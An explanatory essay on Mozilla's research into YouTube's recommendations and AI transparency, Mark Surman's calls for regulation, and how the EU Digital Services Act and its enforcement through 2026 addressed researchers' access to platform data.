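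Designers partly determine how much users' negative feedback affects recommendations. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, 2023) reported that a change to a recommendation model made it respond better to such feedback.

### Whom the 2023 survey reached

Ricks and McCrosky inferred from their results that YouTube was not very interested in what its users want. But their experiment tested the system's outputs, which cannot establish the company's motives. The buttons' weak effect could equally result from neglect or a deliberate trade-off. Mozilla's next study questioned insiders from AI development in general, not from YouTube specifically.

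For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 people and conducted seven interviews. They looked for people on LinkedIn, Twitter, GitHub and Slack who said they worked on AI transparency, asked contacts in AI ethics for names, and approached start-ups that sell transparency services. Most participants built systems for government, public services, health care or finance. Only 19 people finished the 48-question survey. The number of answers varies by question, and the report gives 55 for one question, three more than the number of respondents.

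The authors say that the sample cannot represent AI builders as a whole. Even a random sample of that size would have been too small for precise estimates. For example, 68% of 25 respondents thought that the metric their system optimised matched its stated goal, but with a random sample of 25, the true figure could be anywhere from about 48% to 83%. The survey can still identify problems that exist in some organisations and suggest reasons for them. The way the authors recruited helps a little, because people who specialise in transparency probably work in organisations that take it more seriously than most. If even they report that it gets little support, the situation elsewhere is unlikely to be better.

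Of 24 respondents, 92% said they knew what their system optimised, but about a third of those who answered the next question doubted that it was the right thing. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky see a possible mismatch of this kind at YouTube, which says its recommendations help people find videos they love but does not disclose exactly what its system optimises. The builders' doubts suggest that people inside an organisation sometimes know about such mismatches. Publishing the metric would let outsiders notice them too.

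Respondents also ranked 12 motives for working on transparency. Finding faults and making models more accurate came first, while legal compliance and audits came last. The EU's AI Act was still a draft in early 2023, and few of these builders had much to comply with. Laws could still make a difference despite this ranking, since one interviewee said that management would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory.

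### Explanations that builders do not trust

Much of the research on AI transparency concerns explainability tools, which are meant to explain why an opaque model gave a particular output. LIME, a well-known example, makes small changes to an input, observes how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. A bank could use it to estimate which details of an application counted most towards a refusal. But because the explanation comes from the simple model, it may not match how the original model reached the decision.

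None of the 19 people who answered the question fully trusted such explanations. Twelve (63%) distrusted them outright, and the rest were sceptical or unsure. Respondents complained of explanations that were wrong, misleading or hard to understand. Some interviewees added that specialists who receive the explanations, such as doctors, often do not admit when they are confused, so the developers never learn that an explanation has failed. These are the opinions of very few people about the tools of early 2023, and they do not measure how often the explanations were wrong.

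When people need to trace a decision, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky recommend a model simple enough to inspect directly. They follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who found that a few short rules anyone can read were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. The model's inputs must also mean something to a person. "Loans applied for in the past year" does, but a number computed from hundreds of other numbers may not.

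This is a good argument for bail or credit decisions, where a few facts may contain most of the useful information. It is harder to apply to YouTube, which chooses from an enormous number of videos for each viewer. The authors accept that complex models are sometimes much more accurate. For a system like YouTube's, explanations of single outputs may matter less than other information the authors count as transparency, such as what the system optimises, where its data came from and who is responsible for it.

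### When disclosure replaces accountability

The 2023 survey report calls transparency meaningful when a given audience can understand the information and act on it, for instance by contesting a decision or opting out. An engineer looking for a fault needs different information from someone whose bank has refused them a loan. Builders found it difficult to serve these different audiences. When the survey asked how to do so, half the participants skipped the question, and one interviewee called it the "Million dollar question!" Many used model cards, short documents that describe a model, but ranked them last among the ways of informing clients. They ranked dashboards highly, but none of their organisations offered one.

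Publishing more can make matters worse. A company that has disclosed everything in a long document can hold readers responsible for what happens next, as with privacy policies and cookie banners that people accept without reading. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky warn that transparency then replaces accountability. Feedback buttons can shift responsibility to users in the same way if many users have never heard of them but the company points to them whenever users complain.

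Their remedy for information about AI systems that is too complex for most people is to give it to regulators or other third parties with the expertise to use it. Car buyers similarly rely on regulators and standards bodies to assess safety instead of crash-testing cars themselves.

Little of it seemed to reach watchdogs such as journalists and campaign groups. None of the 26 participants in that part of the survey described any way their organisation informed watchdogs. Some may have left the question blank because they did not know or had tired of a long questionnaire, so the result does not prove that all 26 organisations disclosed nothing. It is consistent with Mozilla's experience of asking YouTube for data, and the authors attribute it to the lack of any legal duty to share information.

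## Surman's case for transparency and audit laws, and what the research added

Surman wanted governments to create the legal duties that the builders' organisations lacked in 2023. He and the foundation's researchers had similar aims but mostly argued for them separately. Mozilla's page on his publications, *Mark Surman*, lists the 2020 paper "Creating Trustworthy AI" and its 2024 update, but none of the YouTube studies.

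### What Surman asked governments to do

Surman wrote Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020) with Becca Ricks, who later co-wrote the report on the 2022 experiment. The paper is dated 15 December, seven months before Mozilla published the Regret rates, so those rates cannot have informed it. The 2019 stories could have, and the paper lists Brandi Geurkink, who created that campaign, among the collaborators. Recommender systems were only a small part of the paper, which also covered monopoly, invasive data collection, discrimination and the treatment of the workers behind AI. On transparency, Surman and Ricks wrote that many companies do not explain how their AI systems work, which makes it harder to hold them to account. They wanted governments to develop the vision and skills to regulate AI effectively, according to the 2024 update by Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, *Accelerating Progress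 Toward Trustworthy AI*.

Surman was no more specific about legislation in two 2023 interviews. In May he told Matsakis that whoever deploys an AI system should be accountable for the harm it causes, such as a biased loan decision or the spread of misinformation. In August he told Tech Brew that governments first had to "get good at regulating", which meant hiring people who could do it. He did not expect a perfect law, but he disagreed with those who thought it was too late to regulate. He cited no YouTube study in either interview.

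Surman cited the research in McKinsey's *Mozilla's Mark Surman*, an undated interview from his time as both president and executive director. He said Mozilla had "done a bunch of research on YouTube", which showed that user controls did not effectively filter out unwanted videos. He named no study, but he was evidently referring to the 2022 experiment. He then argued that a company rewarded for views or advertising revenue might be slow to invest in safety, and that regulation should push it to move faster. He compared the controls to early seatbelts that worked 20% of the time, which he said customers would not accept.

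The experiment only partly supports Surman's claim about the controls, since the best of them prevented 43% of bad recommendations. It did not test his claim about incentives. Surman believed that the companies wanted to fix the problem, whereas his researchers, Ricks and McCrosky, inferred that YouTube was not very interested in what its users want. He concluded that companies should invest more in safety, which is a different demand from opening their systems to auditors.

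On 8 November 2023 Surman spoke at one of the AI Insight Forums, closed-door meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised for American lawmakers. The subject was privacy and liability. In his written submission, Surman (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, asked the Senate to:

- encourage openness and transparency;
- spread liability among the companies that develop and deploy an AI system;
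- pass a federal privacy law;
- fund technologies that protect privacy.

He called for binding rules with transparency as a core principle, but he did not ask for mandatory audits and did not mention YouTube.

Surman argued that transparency would make it easier to decide who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. He imagined a company that adapts an AI laboratory's model into a chatbot for people with mental health problems, and the chatbot then gives harmful advice. The fault might lie in the original model or in the adaptation, and it is hard to tell which without examining both. The 2019 stories would have illustrated the same difficulty, since outsiders could not trace their causes, but Surman did not use them.

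Surman's emphasis had shifted by the February 2024 update to the 2020 paper. He and his colleagues wrote that they had come to see open source and broad market access as key to agency and accountability. They asked lawmakers to protect open source AI, enforce and strengthen competition law, and resist proposals to license large language models. They mentioned the YouTube research in the chapter on consumer awareness and in an appendix, but not in the chapter on regulation.

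In August 2024 Surman discussed SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large AI models that would have required their developers to hire an outside auditor every year. In *A Conversation with Mark Surman, President of Mozilla* (Hendrix, 2024), he thought the bill's intent was good but its wording "really speculative". He worried that it would make small open source projects answer for uses of their models that they could not predict. He did not comment on the audits. The governor vetoed the bill that September. In the same interview Surman called independent watchdogs critical to making social media platforms do their best. He described funding them as Mozilla's contribution and did not ask for a law to give them access.

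Surman consistently favoured outside scrutiny, but Mozilla's 2021 report on YouTube, which he did not write, was much clearer in demanding that platforms submit to audits than he was in interviews or before the Senate.

### The 2021 requests and the Digital Services Act

In that report, Mozilla asked lawmakers for three things. The law that most closely matches these requests is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, and the EU adopted it in October 2022. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube.

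Mozilla's first request was for laws that require platforms to release information and build tools so that researchers can audit their recommender systems. The DSA meets much of this request. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and Article 42 requires them to publish the results. Article 40 lets approved researchers who study risks to society obtain a platform's internal data through a regulator, and lets a wider group get data that is already public.

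Mozilla had wanted more than this for researchers, including the right to run tests on the recommender and read its source code. The DSA lets regulators, not researchers, demand an explanation of how a recommender system is designed and tested. The platform also chooses and pays the firm that audits it each year, whereas Mozilla had public-interest researchers in mind.

Second, Mozilla asked for rules suited to the particular risks of recommender systems. It left the method open but suggested risk assessments or better user controls, and the DSA includes both. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including those from recommendations. Article 38 entitles users to at least one version of the recommender that does not rely on profiling them. Article 27(3) requires platforms that offer several versions to make switching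 between them easy.

Third, Mozilla asked for legal protection for researchers and journalists who investigate platforms without permission. Scraping (collecting data from web pages automatically) and sock puppet audits can break a platform's terms of service. Mozilla was also unsure how far the EU's data protection law and the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allowed such work. It suggested banning platforms from blocking research tools or from limiting how much data those tools can request.

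The DSA offers much less on this point. Its right to public data helps some researchers, but the law provides no general immunity for scraping or using fake accounts, and it gives journalists no right of access as journalists. This is a serious gap because most of the independent evidence about YouTube's recommendations comes from browser extensions and automated accounts. A researcher who relies only on data supplied by YouTube also cannot independently check that it is complete.

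### Whether the research influenced the law

Mozilla noted in its 2021 report that the European Commission's DSA proposal already included data access, so the study could only support that provision or help strengthen it.

The study had time to do so, since it came out in July 2021 and negotiators did not agree on the main text until April 2022. The experiment on YouTube's controls came too late to influence that agreement, because Mozilla was still collecting data for it in June 2022, but it could influence how regulators applied the law.

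Surman and colleagues do not claim in their 2024 report that the YouTube research changed the DSA, though they had good reason to publicise any success with lawmakers. By Mozilla's own assessment in the report, its policy and advocacy teams "played a key role" in a different law, the EU's AI Act, where they had pushed for more transparency and binding rules for the largest models. According to the report, Senator Ed Markey also cited Mozilla's research on privacy in cars when he wrote to 14 car companies about the data they collect. A member of the European Parliament may have used the YouTube study without Mozilla mentioning it, but the study's influence on the DSA is undocumented.

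Surman and colleagues also credited Mozilla's campaign for YouTube's September 2023 announcement that it would open important data to civil society researchers. The DSA is a likelier cause, because its duties had begun to apply to YouTube only in late August, and Mozilla described voluntary access becoming mandatory in its own post about the announcement. YouTube had resisted Mozilla's requests since 2019. The campaign may still have helped indirectly by adding to the pressure for a law.

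The research could also support the case for data access without proving that YouTube does harm. Mozilla argued in 2021 that the limitations of its study showed why YouTube needed to provide data. This is reasonable, but almost any result, including a finding of no harm, would have supported the same conclusion. The argument therefore depends on how little outsiders know and hardly at all on the Regret rates.

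Rules that force a company to change its recommendations need stronger evidence than rules that require transparency. In the conclusion to a policy paper on recommender systems, Mozilla wrote that the effects of these systems remain "poorly understood", and in the next sentence that many of their harms are "already well established". Both statements can be true if they refer to different effects. The first is enough to justify access for researchers, but a law that restricts what YouTube recommends would have to rely on the second, which Mozilla's own studies support less well.

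### Objections to mandatory transparency

Publishing how a system works can help people cheat it. Spammers who knew exactly which signals YouTube's recommender rewards could fake them, and a fraudster who knew what triggers a bank's checks could avoid triggering them. This risk is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to refuse data to a few researchers who must keep it secure, which is the kind of access Mozilla proposed in 2021. The DSA also lets a platform ask a regulator to amend a data request that would create a serious security weakness or expose trade secrets, if the platform suggests another way to meet the researchers' needs.

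McKinsey's interviewer asked Surman how a business can be transparent and still protect its competitive advantage. Surman rejected the idea that trust and profit conflict, and pointed out that Volvo had made its name with the safest car. Volvo's success shows that safety sells, but it doesn't show that a company can reveal its designs without helping its competitors. A better answer would have been that crash tests let buyers compare cars without seeing the blueprints, and audits could do the same for software.

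The Volvo example also fits poorly with Surman's case for regulation, because companies would be trustworthy without a law if it were profitable enough. Surman thought regulation would create the incentive and open up a market for more responsible AI, so the profits he described depended partly on that regulation.

Disclosure may also overwhelm the people it is supposed to help, and the builders Mozilla surveyed in 2023 had not solved this problem. Mozilla's policy paper proposed separate tools for the public, experts and individual users. Under the DSA, users similarly get a short description of the recommender, while approved researchers can get data. This spares users the detail, but they have to trust that someone competent is examining the rest.

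Surman himself also warned the Senate that badly designed rules could create "regulatory moats" around the biggest companies, and gave a restrictive licensing system as an example. Compulsory audits could have a similar effect, because small companies are less able to afford them. The DSA reduces this problem by requiring audits only of the largest platforms and search engines.

Open source AI was Surman's preferred way to combine scrutiny with competition. If developers publish a model's code, its data or the model itself, outsiders can study it without asking permission. He argued that this helps with closed systems too, because researchers had used open models to develop a test for the safety filters of proprietary chatbots. Mozilla added that openness lets governments and public interest groups look for bias and security flaws. Mozilla also had a commercial interest, having put $30 million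 into Mozilla.ai, a company that works on open source AI. Openness of this kind would help less with YouTube, because someone with the recommender's code but no viewing histories still could not tell what it had shown to whom, which Mozilla had been asking about since 2019.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Researchers can now ask for much of the data that YouTube did not give Mozilla in 2019. The detailed EU rules on access to internal data took effect on 29 October 2025. Because Google's European headquarters are in Dublin, the Irish regulator decides whether to approve a request for YouTube's data. An obvious request would be for data on how often YouTube recommends borderline content in each country and language. It is unclear whether Mozilla would qualify, since researchers must be independent of commercial interests and the foundation owns a company whose browser competes with Google's.

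The right to data depends on enforcement. In early 2026, the Commission was still investigating TikTok over researchers' access to data, among other matters, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

YouTube must also commission an audit every year of whether it meets its duties under the DSA, such as assessing risks properly. It could pass even if many people still regret watching videos it recommends.

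The Commission has asked questions about YouTube's recommendations but has gone further with other platforms. In October 2024 it sent YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok formal requests for information about how their recommender systems are designed and work, as EUbusiness' *Brussels questions YouTube, Snapchat, TikTok on harmful content measures* (2024) reported. Such a request is not an accusation. In January 2026 the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover how the company manages the risks of its recommender systems, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

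On 6 November 2026 the European Commission went further, issuing a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA because its "For You" feed could draw users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. The Commission found that TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok can still contest the finding, and faces a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue if it stands. Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, so YouTube had faced no such challenge in the seven years since Mozilla's first letter.

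A complaint about YouTube's controls is pending in Belgium. In March 2026 EDRi (2026), a Brussels-based association of digital rights groups, told the Belgian regulator that YouTube steers people towards recommendations based on profiling, and that the alternative required by Article 38 is counter-intuitive and hard to reach. EDRi also cited Article 25, which forbids deceptive design. Mozilla had asked YouTube in 2021 to let people opt out of personalised recommendations, and the dispute is now about whether people can find that option.

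Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also let the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These powers are aimed at models such as those behind chatbots, not at YouTube's recommender.

The United States has relied on voluntary pledges. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Google and five other companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what those standards are.

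### What became of Mozilla's research programme

In 2021 Mozilla promised to keep running RegretsReporter and to add an easier way to reject videos, which it did for the 2022 experiment. By February 2024 its Open Source Research and Investigations team had taken over the YouTube studies, and the foundation was expanding its crowdsourced research to TikTok.

That November the foundation laid off 30% of its staff and eliminated its advocacy division, TechCrunch reported. Ashley Boyd was leading Mozilla's advocacy when she defended the 2019 stories. It is unclear what happened to the research team or whether anybody still maintains RegretsReporter. The cuts came about a year before researchers could first apply for YouTube's internal data under the DSA.
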